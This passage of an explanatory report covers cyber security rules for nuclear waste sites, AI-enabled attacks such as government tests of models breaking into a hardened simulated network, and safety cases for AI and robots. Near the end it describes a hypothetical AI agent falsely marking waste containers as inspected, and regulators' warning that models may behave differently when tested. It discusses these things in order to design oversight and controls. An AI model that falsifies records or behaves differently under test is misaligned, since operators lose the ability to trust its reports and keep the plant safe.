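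Lyman is a long-standing critic of the NRC and the industry, and this article does not discuss the change for dry stores. Neither Lyman nor the NRC has published evidence that would settle whether switching rules would make a store less secure, or by how much.

### Britain: the operator proposes and the regulator approves

Britain relies on the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, which cover reactors, reprocessing plants and stores of nuclear material. An operator must write a security plan and get the Office for Nuclear Regulation to approve it. Failing to follow the approved plan is a crime. The regulations also apply to companies that transport nuclear material or hold sensitive nuclear information away from a site, so a supplier with drawings of a waste store has legal duties of its own.

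Since 2017, ONR has judged these plans against its *Security Assessment Principles*, which describe the outcomes an operator should achieve and leave the operator to propose how to achieve them. Cyber security is one of the ten main principles, which also cover leadership, supply chains and the trustworthiness of staff. ONR expects stronger protection where the possible consequences are more serious.

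For example, a rule requiring antivirus software on every computer would be useless for a crane controller that cannot run it. Under the British system, the operator could instead isolate the controller, block its unused ports and check its program regularly. ONR would ask for evidence that these measures together gave enough protection. The operator could use the same method for a new kind of robot without waiting for the law to change.

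Outcome-based regulation has drawbacks. Operators may not know in advance what ONR will accept, and two inspectors might judge the same evidence differently. Prosecuting a company for missing a broadly worded outcome could also be hard. The Sellafield prosecution avoided that difficulty because the company had plainly not kept specific promises in its approved plan, such as the annual checks. An outcome-based system therefore still needs some commitments that are easy to verify.

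General cyber law also affects companies that supply nuclear sites. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 set security duties for many essential services, and in November 2025 the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to widen those duties. As introduced, the bill covered companies that manage computer systems for others, and let regulators designate suppliers whose failure could cause serious disruption. This could help a waste site whose IT contractor serves many industries, because the site alone may have little power to make the contractor improve its security.

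### Finland, Canada and France

Finland comes closest to treating the whole fuel cycle in the same way. Its law counts a large store or a repository as a nuclear facility, just like a reactor. YVL A.12, the Finnish regulator STUK's guide on managing information security at nuclear facilities, therefore applies directly to Posiva's repository and surface plant as well as to power plants.

Canada's national standard for nuclear cyber security, N290.7, covered power plants and small reactors when it came out in 2014, and the 2021 edition covers nuclear facilities more generally. A standard like this becomes binding when the regulator makes it a condition of a site's licence, so the title alone does not show which waste sites must follow it.

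France gives part of the job to its national cyber security agency, ANSSI. A 2013 law lets the government impose security rules on the most important computers of "operators of vital importance" in nuclear power and other industries. These operators must report serious incidents and accept inspections. The list of operators is secret, which may help protect them but makes it hard for outsiders to check that it includes every important waste site.

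These differences are in what the rules cover, and even a broad rule can be badly enforced. Britain's regulations covered Sellafield throughout the years it missed its checks. But an inspector can act only if there is a requirement to enforce, and there may be no detailed public cyber requirement for an American dry store.

### Do any of the rules mention robots?

Hardly any of the rules and guides specifically address robots or autonomy. The IAEA's computer security guides, section 73.54 and the British regulations are all written for computers or equipment in general. The NRC presented its June 2026 proposal partly as a way to accommodate new digital systems, yet neither the storage section nor the cybersecurity section discusses robots or autonomy. The proposal mentions uncrewed aircraft, but as something suspicious that a site might have to report. Regulators have begun to publish views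 on AI, but these are not binding.

General wording has the advantage of not going out of date when the machines change. A robot is a computer with motors and sensors, so an operator can classify it like any other computer system. A robot that lifts open containers of waste needs much more protection than one that only photographs pipes. If the same robot does both jobs, it should always have the stricter protection, because a change made to it during the harmless job could still be there during the dangerous one.

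The general rules do not specify how much autonomy a machine may have. They do not specify when a person must approve a movement, how quickly that person must be able to stop it, or how to reassess a robot after its software changes. Each operator has to work this out with its regulator, which may have no guidelines for robots either, as at Halden.

European machinery law is more explicit. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, has requirements for autonomous mobile machines and for protecting control systems against tampering. But it excludes machines for nuclear installations if following the regulation could undermine nuclear safety. The exclusion is reasonable, because a safety feature that suits a factory might be wrong in a shielded cell. For example, a robot that stops whenever it loses contact with its operator is usually safe in a factory, but at a nuclear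 site it might block the only route to a leaking container.

American rules could treat a robot differently when an operator moves it between buildings. Inside an operating power plant, section 73.54 would cover the robot's computers if they were connected with safety, security or emergency work. At a separate dry store on the same site, a robot with the same software might not have to meet any specific cyber rule. The supplier would have little reason to build in stronger protection for the store's owner unless the owner asked for it in the contract.

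## Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

For now, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders at waste and spent fuel sites. Attackers can try a new tool on the day it comes out, while a site may need months to install one software update on a crane. The advantage is greatest for someone who wants to steal information or stop work. It is much smaller for someone who wants to release radioactive material, because AI does not weaken thick walls, sealed casks or hardwired interlocks.

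Regulation changes more slowly than attackers or defenders do. The NRC took nearly 17 years to drop its storage rule, while AI's ability to break into computers rose sharply between April and December 2026.

### What British officials expect by 2028

In its annual review, published in November 2026, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that by 2028 criminals will have attacked Britain's critical national infrastructure with ransomware that uses AI, according to *AI-powered malware ‘highly likely’ to be used to hack UK infrastructure* (Milmo, 2026). That infrastructure includes energy, transport, food, health and finance. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a chance of about 80 to 90 percent.

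The forecast concerns at least one attack anywhere in those industries, so it says little about any single site. Suppose that 500 organisations run such infrastructure and all face the same risk. An 85 percent chance of at least one attack would then mean that each organisation's own chance is:

1 − 0.15^(1/500) = about 0.4 percent

An attack would also count if the criminals could have managed it without AI.

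The NCSC's separate forecast about old technology matters more at the back end of the fuel cycle, where equipment stays in use for decades. In a June 2026 lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said attackers "will likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology on a large scale, according to RUSI's summary, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. On 8 July, the government told Parliament that the same outcome was "highly likely", according to EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Either the NCSC became more confident within a few weeks or someone paraphrased its forecast loosely.

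Horne returned to the problem of old technology in November. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Horne's warning of a "real prospect" of such a rise. Horne gave this warning because attackers can now find and use long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", and blamed organisations that put off upgrades to save money.

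The UK government says in its guide to the 2026 risk register that AI can automate attacks, make them faster and "lower the barrier for entry". More people could then attempt the kind of disruption in the register's nuclear scenario, where a site stops work as a precaution.

Early signs suggest that these forecasts are coming true. At the start of November, officials had seen a surge in software fixes but no matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It gave no count and stressed that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers had become faster and more persistent, and their attacks cost less.

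### What AI has done in tests

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted access to a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Selected organisations could use it to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

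Defenders benefit most from AI getting better at finding flaws, because they can fix a flaw without exploiting it. A large improvement mainly in exploiting flaws therefore favours attackers, although it also helps defenders work out which flaws are dangerous.

The restriction gave defenders only a short head start. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026).

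The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

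KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The median cost was $168, which would hardly limit even a small criminal group.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. The network was smaller than most real ones, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. The NCSC warned against treating the result as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation".

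The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those below its recommended standards. An operator that has skipped its independent security checks has no good way of knowing whether its network is one of them. The NCSC also expects risk assessments from 2025 or earlier to be out of date, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports its call for organisations to revisit them.

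Safeguards on commercial models may not help for long. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and try to remove its safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that such models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months, while AISI's work suggests four to six months. The NCSC expects open models to roughly match the Zero Energy results during 2027. A site that stops its cranes for maintenance once a year may have only one more chance to update them before then.

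### Why breaking into a computer is not enough

Despite its name, Zero Energy imitates the office network of a commercial research company, not a power plant, so the models did not have to move a machine or get past an interlock.

To cause a particular physical effect at a waste plant, an attacker would need to understand the process, reach the right equipment and overcome protections that may contain no software. AI helps least with overcoming those protections.

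Testing an attack would also be harder. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out the argument of Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, that attacking suits AI because malicious code clearly either works or doesn't. AISI's two successful models relied on this sort of feedback, forming ideas about the network and testing them. But many waste plants are one of a kind, so an outsider has no copy to practise on. A failed attempt on the real plant might trip an interlock or alert the staff.

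The invented figures used earlier for barriers show the difference this makes. That site had a 0.1 chance each year of a break-in, a 0.05 chance that the intruder then reached the handling controls, and a 0.001 chance that an independent interlock failed. Suppose that AI triples the first figure and doubles the second. The yearly chance of an unsafe movement becomes:

0.3 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 30 in a million

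This is six times the original figure of 5 in a million, but it is still small. If the interlock shares the crane's software and fails half the time, the result is much worse:

0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.5 percent

The annual chance of a break-in has risen from 10 to 30 percent with either interlock, and a break-in alone may stop work.

Attackers need less specialist knowledge to do harm through simpler equipment. Horne also cited attacks on European supermarkets in which, Milmo reports, hackers raised fridge temperatures to more than 50 °C, enough to spoil food. Moving a fuel assembly unsafely is much harder, but a nuclear site also has ordinary heating, ventilation and refrigeration equipment, and the graded approach should cover that too.

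### What could weaken this argument

Of the three obstacles, attackers will probably overcome their lack of process knowledge first. AI is good at explaining technical documents, so stolen drawings and manuals may become useful to people who could not understand them before. Operators therefore have more reason to protect old documents, including copies held by suppliers. An accurate digital model of a plant needs similar protection, because it could give outsiders some of the feedback they now lack.

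As more sites use the same control platforms, attackers also have less to learn about each site. They may gain access more easily too, if AI helps them impersonate a colleague or a job applicant.

Independent protections should remain effective longest, but only if operators keep them independent. The danger is that a site gradually replaces wired interlocks with programmable ones while AI is making programmable equipment easier to attack.

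Past forecasts are another reason for caution. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC judged fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. The Zero Energy result does not quite refute this, since nobody was defending the network, but it came closer than many readers of the forecast would have expected. A safety case that relies on attackers not understanding the plant should therefore include a date for rechecking that assumption.

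### Finding and repairing flaws first

Defenders can use the same skills to find flaws in their own systems. The British government tried this in Project DROMOS, planned as a four-week pilot and then extended to live government networks. AI found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities", according to Martin. Software makers are also fixing far more flaws than before. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many robots use, fixed more than a thousand in one month.

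The NCSC's annual review concludes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the network, can change it and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. Chismon had argued in September that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". These views are compatible, because owning the network is a lasting advantage but defenders have to do a lot of work before they can fully exploit it with AI.

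Chismon's main reason is that defenders work on live systems. An attacker whose attempt fails can try again, but a defender's bad update can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Defenders' success is also harder to measure, since a day without incidents may mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

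The NCSC suggests judging automated defence by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. An AI system that quarantines a suspicious email on one office computer does well on all five, because staff can release the email if the system was wrong. One that changes the settings of the pumps cooling liquid waste does badly on most of them. At a waste site, AI could reasonably quarantine emails by itself, but it should only recommend changes to the pump settings.

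The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents that would detect and block attacks. A further £70 million will pay for a centre that uses AI to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure. Both could help nuclear operators, though Chismon warns that they should keep improving their security by ordinary means rather than wait for such systems.

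In 2025 the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the British public body that owns Sellafield, opened the Group Cyberspace Collaboration Centre in Cumbria. Cyber security, digital and engineering staff from the authority's companies can meet there to prepare for attacks and study new technology, including AI and robotics. Few people in the industry understand both cyber security and old nuclear equipment, so a shared centre makes sense. Its value will depend on whether the sites can install what it recommends.

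Limited access to the best AI models is another obstacle for defenders. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at Surrey University, told Milmo that attackers would find flaws first if defenders could not use these models. Programmes such as Project Glasswing give selected organisations early access, but these may not include the small specialist suppliers that make much of the equipment at a waste site. The site often cannot repair the software itself, because only the supplier has the original code. If the supplier has closed down, AI might help engineers understand the old program, but someone would still have to show that the repaired version was safe.

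### Detecting false readings

AI can also look for signs that someone has falsified instrument readings, as happened at Natanz. Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) tested this on data from PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University, in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*.

Researchers trained a neural network on records of 47 complete operating runs, each about an hour and a half long, and then on 24 rapid shutdowns. The network learned to compress nine readings, such as reactor power and control rod positions, and then reconstruct them. Its reconstructions are accurate when the readings fit together in the usual way. A large error suggests that something is wrong, and a further calculation estimates how much each reading contributed to the error.

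The researchers then created six test cases in which a reactor that was shutting down seemed to be running steadily. They falsified one reading in the first case and six in the last. In every case, the system identified how many readings were false, and for how long, with at least 95 percent accuracy. Training on the operating runs took about four hours on an ordinary graphics card, so computing costs would not stop a waste site from trying the method.

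The results are promising but narrow. All six cases involved the same kind of event, and three of the nine readings were always genuine, so the system could compare the false readings with true ones. PUR-1 produces at most 10 kilowatts of heat, about 300,000 times less than a large power reactor. Its fully digital controls record more than 2,000 values, while an old waste plant may have few sensors and poor records. A faulty sensor can also cause a large error, so staff would still have to investigate.

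Vasili and colleagues expect the method to work on other systems with predictable patterns. A crane that moves the same type of cask along the same route would be a good candidate. Decommissioning would be much harder, because the building and the work keep changing, which would leave the network little stable behaviour to learn.

False alarms could be a problem even at a suitable site. A detector that checks the readings once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm once in every 10,000 checks would produce about 53 false alarms a year. If a real attack happened once in 50 years, staff would investigate more than 2,600 false alarms for each real attack, and they might stop taking alarms seriously. Requiring a second, separate instrument to disagree with the readings before the alarm sounds would prevent many of the false alarms.

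### Hours against months

Defenders of old equipment are weakest on speed. Attackers were already exploiting flaws within days of their discovery, and AI could cut that to hours, according to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure*. The NCSC now wants organisations to update internet-connected systems "within hours (rather than days)".

That is realistic for an office laptop but rarely for a crane. The table compares the two at a hypothetical waste plant that stops its crane for maintenance once a year.

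| Step (all times invented) | Office laptop | Crane controller |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier adapts the fix to its product | None | 1 month |
| Site tests the fix | 1 day | 2 months |
| Safety engineers approve it | None | 1 month |
| Staff wait for a suitable time to install it | 1 day | 6 months on average |
| Total | 2 days | 10 months |

The delay determines how many known flaws remain open at any time:

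open flaws = new fixes per year × average delay in years

If the crane's supplier announces 12 fixes a year, about 10 are waiting to be installed at any time. If AI triples the number of flaws that people find, about 30 will be waiting, even if the site installs each fix as quickly as before. The laptop would average 0.2 after the same increase. So when well-meaning researchers use AI to find more flaws, they help owners who can update quickly but may temporarily harm those who can't, because attackers also learn about the flaws from the announcements.

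Stopping the crane every three months instead of once a year would cut the average delay to five and a half months and the number of open flaws from 30 to about 17. It would also interrupt work four times as often, and every update carries a small risk of breaking something. AI could shorten the testing by comparing the old and new versions, but it cannot make a planned stop come sooner. Replacing the whole control system may take years, since the site has to design, buy, test and get approval for the new one.

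Websites can limit access when a serious software flaw is found, but some nuclear equipment has to keep running. In October 2026, AI helped researchers find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by almost 70 percent of websites. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). A nuclear plant can similarly park a crane, but it has to keep cooling its liquid waste.

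Isolating equipment that must keep running is usually the quickest way to defend it. The NCSC advises owners to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems they cannot scan, update or monitor. Staff can cut a connection in minutes, even when a flaw has no fix, provided they have practised running the equipment without that connection. The flaw remains, but an AI system working over the internet can no longer reach it directly.

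## What changes when AI directs the work?

Engineers can list most of the ways a fixed program might fail and test for each one, but they can't do this for AI that has learned from examples. Such AI can handle objects and situations that no programmer described, but for the same reason nobody can predict all its mistakes. A site that uses it has to rely on people or simpler equipment to stop a mistake from doing harm.

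How hard that is depends on what the AI does. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, describes four levels of autonomy: AI can give information, give advice, have limited control of equipment, or act with full autonomy. The table divides the work by task instead.

| What the AI does | Example | What a wrong output could cause | Who or what would catch it |
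|---|---|---|---|
| Advises a person | Estimates how runny some sludge is | An operator puts too much or too little in a container | The operator, if they don't simply accept the estimate |
| Recognises or sorts material | Picks out certain items from mixed waste | Waste goes to the wrong kind of store | A radiation detector that does not use AI |
| Chooses a machine's actions | Steers a survey robot around a storage pond | The robot hits something or gets stuck | A separate device that cuts the power |

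### AI that advises a person

AI advice is already common at American power reactors. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all 94 reactors had the chance to use AI in their operations in 2026, and that most took it. One product is NIVA, a virtual assistant that Atomic Canyon developed with industry bodies and launched in August, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026).

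British waste companies are considering more specialised advice from AI. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month project in which regulators and companies worked through possible uses of AI before anyone applied for approval. Sellafield Ltd and Nuclear Restoration Services, which is decommissioning Britain's older reactors, joined the discussions on waste.

Under one proposal, a camera would film drops of sludge falling, and software would calculate how stiff the sludge was from how each drop changed shape. An operator would use that number to decide how full to load a waste container. In early 2026 the developers had not yet collected the training data, which they would probably get by filming materials of known stiffness on a test rig. Sellafield Ltd has estimated the potential saving at £100 million to £500 million.

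The provisional target is for the AI to be right about at least two drops in every set of three. Suppose that it judges each drop correctly 80 percent of the time and that its errors are independent. The chance of getting at least two right is:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = about 90 percent

The errors may not be independent, though. A dirty lens could spoil all three measurements, making three drops no better than one. Such a target would be far too low for an interlock, but it may be good enough for advice if the operator has other ways to judge the sludge.

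The operator is a weaker safeguard than this suggests. According to Adelard, people who have seen AI do well on easy cases tend to trust it on hard ones, while those who have seen many false alarms may ignore a real one. A site might also introduce AI so that it can employ less skilled staff, who would be less able to spot the AI's mistakes. Adelard's companion study, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), warns about outputs that are "plausible but wrong", and an operator could not tell a false stiffness reading from a true one by looking at it.

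Advice can also do harm gradually. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a power plant's turbine. The turbine then breaks down more often, and each breakdown can force the reactor's safety systems to act. At a waste plant, similar advice about ventilation fans might look sensible for years before breakdowns increased.

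### AI that recognises and sorts waste

The British project also looked at AI that recognises particular items in mixed waste, a job that people now do by eye. A radiation detector that doesn't use AI then checks the items the AI has picked out. The aim is to separate intermediate-level from low-level waste faster. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority has estimated that autonomous sorting could save more than £400 million across its sites.

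Putting intermediate-level waste in a low-level disposal site is the more serious of the two possible mistakes, because the site was not designed for it and the waste could expose people to radiation. Putting low-level waste in an intermediate-level store mostly wastes money and space. Developers can make the AI more cautious, but it will then flag more harmless items that someone has to deal with.

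According to ONR, the manual process, which also uses radiation checks, sends no items to the wrong place, while the AI currently detects about 80 percent of the items it should. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 items that belong in the intermediate-level store. The AI would find 800 and miss 200. A detector that checked only the 800 would catch none of the 200. If the site also passed the waste the AI didn't flag through a detector that missed one item in 100, only two of the 200 would get through. Raising the AI's detection rate to 90 percent without that second check would still let 100 through.

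ONR suggests that operators start with strict checks and relax them if experience shows that they are unnecessary. This only works if the designers allow for later changes. A system that works well in one store needs a new assessment before it is used in another, because the waste there may look different from the examples the system learned from.

Updates are also harder to check when AI directs the work. When a programmer changes a robot's path by three centimetres, a colleague can compare the two versions and look for anything else that has changed. Adelard points out that retraining an AI model can alter its behaviour in ways that have no obvious connection to the new data. Retraining may correct one mistake and introduce another. A reviewer can't find the new mistake by reading the model file, so the site has to repeat much of its testing.

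The waste proposals avoid a worse version of this problem because their models would stop learning before they went into use. A model that kept learning would gradually become different from the one the site had tested.

Training data also needs protection, because someone who altered it could change what the AI recognises. Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities* reports that the IAEA has started a research project on securing AI in nuclear facilities, which covers data manipulation among other risks.

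### A safety case for an autonomous robot

AI that moves a machine is harder to approve because a person may not have time to check each decision. In 2020, Luckcuck and Farrell described workshops which showed that the industry had no standard way to develop autonomous robots that others could verify.

Three years later, Anderson and Dennis (2023) outlined a possible British safety case for such a robot in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*. A safety case is the documented argument and evidence that a machine is safe enough to operate. ONR and Sellafield Ltd commented on this one. The robot was hypothetical, so parts of the case are placeholders.

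The robot floats on a storage pond more than 10 metres deep and surveys it. It could splash contaminated water, break down out of reach or ignite hydrogen at the surface, but the safety case focuses on collisions with the pond or its contents. Anderson and Dennis assumed that a collision would cause a dose of less than 2 millisieverts, roughly what a person receives from natural sources in a year. They proposed two ways to prevent collisions.

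The simpler method is to surround the robot with whiskers like a cat's. When a whisker touches something, it presses a switch, and a relay cuts the power to the propellers. The safety claim doesn't depend on the AI, so the AI can steer the robot in any way. Engineers already know how to test switches and relays, so Anderson and Dennis were reasonably certain that a site could use this method now.

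Its main drawback is that the robot can only stop, even when turning away would be better. The AI also has to steer reasonably well, because if the robot keeps bumping into things, the switches will wear out and the operators may be tempted to disable them.

The more ambitious method lets the robot avoid the obstacle:

1. An AI system looks for obstacles in camera images, while a separate sensor, such as an ultrasonic one, looks for them without AI.
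2. If either detects an obstacle, a reasoning program uses written rules to choose a response, such as steering away or reversing.
3. If the program takes too long, a timer triggers a default action, such as a complete stop.

Engineers can check the rules with model checking, in which software explores every situation the rules allow and looks for one that breaks a safety requirement. They can't check the image recognition this way, so Anderson and Dennis did not rely on it in the safety case, although it can still trigger a response.

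Suppose, using invented figures, that the camera system misses one obstacle in ten and the other sensor misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only once in 1,000. The safety case has to allow for the camera system missing everything, so it can be based only on the other sensor's rate of one in 100. The AI may cut missed obstacles by a factor of ten, but nobody can yet prove this to a regulator.

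The reasoning program was not ready either. The available tools were academic software and relied on Java rather than a language meant for safety-critical work. Anderson and Dennis thought the method itself was sound and could become usable in the medium term. Until then, the tools are not ready for sites where safety depends on the robot's own decisions, for example because stopping would be dangerous.

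### Testing the idea on a real robot

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a simple version of a separate safety program and put it on a four-wheeled inspection robot. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is software that many companies and researchers use to connect the parts of a robot. One part of their design handles navigation and another can overrule it:

1. The navigation software uses a laser scanner and a map to choose a path, then sends speed commands to the wheels.
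2. The safety program monitors the scanner's readings. If anything is within 5 centimetres, it sends a stop signal.
3. A third program passes on the speed commands unless it has received a stop signal, in which case it replaces them with zero.

Model checking showed that whenever the safety program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. A proof using a simplified model of the third program showed that its logic gives a stop signal priority.

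The researchers then tested the robot in a simulated nuclear waste store, where it had to visit three inspection points and return. It came too close to walls and objects so often that they adjusted the navigation settings. Even then, the safety program had to intervene several times. In the laboratory, they moved some cones and barrels from their mapped positions and moved others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time, though the paper does not give the number of trials.

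The proof shows that the robot "eventually" stops, but it does not cover timing. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers 5 centimetres every tenth of a second, so a stop after one second would satisfy the proof but not prevent a collision. The tests give some evidence that the robot reacts fast enough.

The navigation and safety programs also shared a laser scanner and computing hardware, so a single fault or intruder could affect both. Benjumea and colleagues wanted to separate the two programs fully in later versions. They also warned that stopping is not always safe, because the robot might halt beside something hazardous. A full safety case would have to define where the robot can safely stop and how to recover it.

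A bumper switch would meet this one requirement about as well, and it would need far less proof that it works. The design would be more useful if the safety program could choose between several responses, such as backing away from a radiation source before stopping, though each added response would need its own checks.

### What nuclear regulators have said

The 2024 paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators is the main joint statement on AI in nuclear facilities. It is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and each regulator can still reach its own decision about the same system. The paper sorts AI by how much autonomy it has and how serious its failure would be:

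| | A person checks or decides | The AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Most freedom to use AI | The system needs regular upkeep, and people have less time to correct faults |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | People must check outputs thoroughly before using them | The AI must work properly, or more robust systems must limit the harm |

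According to CNSC, ONR and NRC, there is no method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. They also say that testing alone cannot give enough assurance, because most AI systems are too complex. They mainly advise putting limits around the AI, using the simplest technology that will work. For example, if conventional equipment allows a crane to move only within a safe area and at a safe speed, the AI's commands to the crane matter much less.

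An operator has to show that an AI system is safe enough within its limits and that it does the job better than the alternatives. Safety alone doesn't justify using the system because, as Adelard notes, even a random number generator would be safe inside tight enough limits.

More recent statements mostly agree with the 2024 paper. The British sandbox project found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses could not meet existing rules, though its report is not a formal regulatory position. The project covered only AI trained for a single task, which is easier to check than generative AI that does many tasks. ONR (2026) describes the project as a way to explore how companies could show that a new system is acceptable before using it more widely.

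The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* describes a similar exercise run by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. Participants saw considerable value in using AI to monitor nuclear operations, but concluded that an AI system's ability to explain itself is not enough where safety consequences are higher. This is sensible, since an AI system can give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

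Progress has been slower in safety systems than in office and advisory work. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) describes adoption as early, with pilot projects and limited use. In March 2026 the consultancy Adelard judged that the British industry was still near the start of its first phase of preparation. It recommended developing methods for AI with limited control before attempting full autonomy. It expects regulators to be able to accept the first systems for less critical jobs within about five years, and for more critical jobs within three to ten.

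### China's plan for the whole life of a nuclear system

China's plans are more ambitious. In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented an AI design for ADANES, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, at a conference in Shanghai. In this system, a particle accelerator supplies the neutrons that keep the reactor running, so the chain reaction dies away when the accelerator stops, though the fuel still gives off decay heat. The academy has also proposed using ADANES to recycle spent fuel, so it could eventually matter a great deal to the back end of the fuel cycle.

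The AI design has five layers: shared data, physics models, equipment control, coordination of AI agents, and continuous improvement. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) describes it as covering everything from design to decommissioning. The claim about decommissioning has weak support, because the China Daily report that the article quotes lists only design, commissioning, operation and maintenance.

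The plan also combines features that, according to British advice, are the hardest to justify. A layer for continuous improvement suggests that the AI may change after approval, though Zaremba does not explain how. For now, ADANES shows what Chinese researchers want to build but provides no evidence that AI can safely run a waste plant. China is developing a platform to test the design, and its results would be much better evidence than the announcement.

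### AI agents with broader goals

An AI agent works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or other programs. Adelard includes these agents in its category of full autonomy. Developers typically give them goals to reach or conditions to avoid, and can easily leave something out. In an unusual situation, the agent might then do something the developers never intended, even though a person reading the same instructions would understand what they meant.

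A site might ask an AI agent to clear a backlog of waste containers awaiting inspection. The agent could clear the list by marking every container as inspected, without anyone looking at them. The site could forbid this shortcut, but only if someone there had anticipated it.

Adelard doubts that anyone could identify every sequence of actions such a system might take, let alone decide which are safe. A monitor could therefore react only once the plant had entered an unsafe state. That might be soon enough for a slow crane, but a false inspection record could go unnoticed for years.

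### How much of this applies to a waste site?

Very little of this applies to AI that only recognises waste. An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a label. It has no tools, so it can't log in to another computer or turn off an alarm. It can still be wrong, but only by giving the wrong label from a small set.

If a robot chooses its own path but works inside a closed concrete cell and can only drive and stop, engineers can limit the harm it could cause without knowing what it will do. Adelard thinks full autonomy will probably be acceptable only in cases like this, or where safety is not involved.

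These problems matter more when a site's engineering office uses general-purpose agents. An agent might write a robot's program, schedule maintenance or update inventory records without controlling a machine directly. Even a site that bans agents may receive their work in the products it buys, which Adelard expects to contain more and more AI-written software.

Some plants have had network connections that their owners had forgotten, so an operator should test whether an AI agent is isolated before using it. Telling the agent not to leave the network is not enough if an outside connection exists.

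### Treating an AI model as an insider

A site could treat a general-purpose agent as a possible insider. The agent would have authorised access, and it might cause harm by mistake or because someone had tampered with it.

The separation of duties that limits a human programmer would also work for an AI agent. If an agent writes a new path for the robot that puts lids on waste boxes, the agent should not be able to approve the file, install it or alter the record of what the agent did. A request to stop should not have to pass through the agent's software.

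Other protections against human insiders work less well against AI models. The IAEA expects most insiders to stop if they are likely to be identified, but there is little reason to think this prospect would deter an AI model. Vetting a model has to rely on testing, but CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that AI models may perform differently in tests and in real use.

Two copies of a model are much more alike than two employees. If one copy writes a program and another reviews it, both may miss the same mistake, so the review should include a person or a different kind of check. If several sites use one supplier's model, the same mistake could affect them all at once.

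Comparing an AI model to an insider is useful because the site then restricts the model's access without first deciding whether it is trustworthy. The comparison is less useful for simple AI such as a sludge camera, which needs calibration and a backup measurement. Treating the camera as an insider would add paperwork without making it more accurate.

### Weighing the gains against the new failures

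AI can reduce harm mainly by keeping workers away from radiation and helping them empty dangerous buildings sooner. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of a glovebox, where the chance that AI damages the box may be negligible compared with the benefit of lowering workers' radiation dose. The designers would still need a plan for recovering from a failure.

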